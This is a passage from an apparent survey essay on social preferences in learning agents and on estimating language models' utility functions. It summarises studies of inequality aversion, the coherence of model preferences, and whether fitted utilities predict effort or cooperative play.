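When the first player cooperates, the second gains 1 by defecting and also reduces the gap between them from 5 years to 2. With Fehr and Schmidt's function, this makes defecting better by 1 + 3α, so the more the second player dislikes being behind, the stronger the temptation to defect. Demir and colleagues rescale each player's payoffs so that the player's own worst result is 0 and best is 1. Mutual cooperation then gives both players 0.67, and each prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if β is above 1/3. In longer games, the agents rescale using the lowest and highest running totals they have had so far. Demir and colleagues report that when agents were in unequal positions, cooperation emerged faster with these changes than with the existing methods.

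The rescaling ignores the five extra years, which is acceptable if the longer sentence is deserved. But if one agent has worse land than another, the same rescaling would hide an inequality that a fair-minded agent might want to correct.

Another difficulty is that these agents read each other's rewards directly, which people can't do. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent sees what the others observe and do, but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own reward, then uses that to estimate what it would have earned in another's place. In three games, the best such agents did better than selfish learners in both total reward and Nash welfare, the product of the agents' rewards, which falls sharply if one of them gets very little. In Clean Up with inequality aversion, they earned more in total than agents that saw the true rewards, and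 the worst-off agent got more than twice as much.

These agents are paternalistic in the sense used earlier, because they judge how others are doing by what they themselves would value. This does no harm when everyone likes apples equally, but when tastes differ, an agent may work hard to give others something they don't want.

Mohamed and colleagues also found that the most productive arrangements often left one agent with almost nothing. They gave agents a record of who had done well in earlier rounds, which led them to take turns doing the job that left an agent with less reward in one of the games.

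### Reading a utility function off a language model

Programmers write the social preferences of the agents in these games, but nobody directly writes those of language models, so researchers try to infer them from the models' choices. In one sense, this always succeeds. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that when a model must answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), the rule by which it picks the token is exactly a standard economic model of choice, in which options with higher utility are more likely to be chosen. Researchers therefore need to test whether the utilities stay the same when the question changes. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' choices were coherent in their economic content but sensitive to features that should be irrelevant.

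In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models have coherent preferences over many kinds of outcomes, and that larger models are more coherent. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this with a method similar to the small improvements discussed earlier. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this condition in 41.3% of the comparisons when it answered at once and in 58.6% when it could reason first. A smaller version of the model did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%.

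The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. A model with a gap in its preferences might also choose arbitrarily between two options, so some dips might reflect incomplete preferences instead of contradictory ones. Even so, a single stable utility function doesn't describe these results well.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether such utilities motivate a model to act. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won a competition. Judges who didn't know the outcome compared entries written for an outcome the model ranked high with entries written for one it ranked low.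 Entries for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Entries written after the researchers urged a model to do its best won 76.8% of the time against entries written without the urging.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and a conscientious writer might do her best for any harmless cause. But the promised outcome sometimes mattered, because entries written for a clearly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. The fitted utilities summarise how a model answers one kind of question, which, as with people, doesn't establish that they are its motives.

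*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) is the most direct study of social preferences. It estimates how much weight three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, give to their own payoff, a partner's payoff, the gap between the two, and the environment. Each model took 15 tests, most of them adapted from experiments with people, and played 500 variations of each of three games about shared resources. A model that contributes little to a common fund may give no weight to its partner's payoff, or it may just fail to plan ahead. The study therefore estimates preferences together with tendencies to make mistakes, such as looking only one round ahead or repeating the last move.

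In the tests, all three models put about as much weight on a partner's payoff as on their own, but in every game the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The weight on the gap between the two payoffs was near zero in both settings. In the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models also earned more for themselves than the tests predicted, so poor planning can't fully explain the difference between the tests and the games.

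The estimates were still partly informative. In the games, the average weight on the partner was 0.05 when Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about themselves, and 0.93 when the models were told to care only about the partner. Estimates from one game also helped predict choices in another. But a model told to care only about the environment put a weight of 0.99 on it in one game and 0.42 in another.

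Abels and colleagues acknowledge that each game had only one description, that the partners followed announced rules, and that their method can't separate preferences from mistakes with certainty. Their utility function also doesn't allow a negative weight on the partner's payoff as such, so an estimate near zero could come from either a selfish model or a mildly spiteful one.
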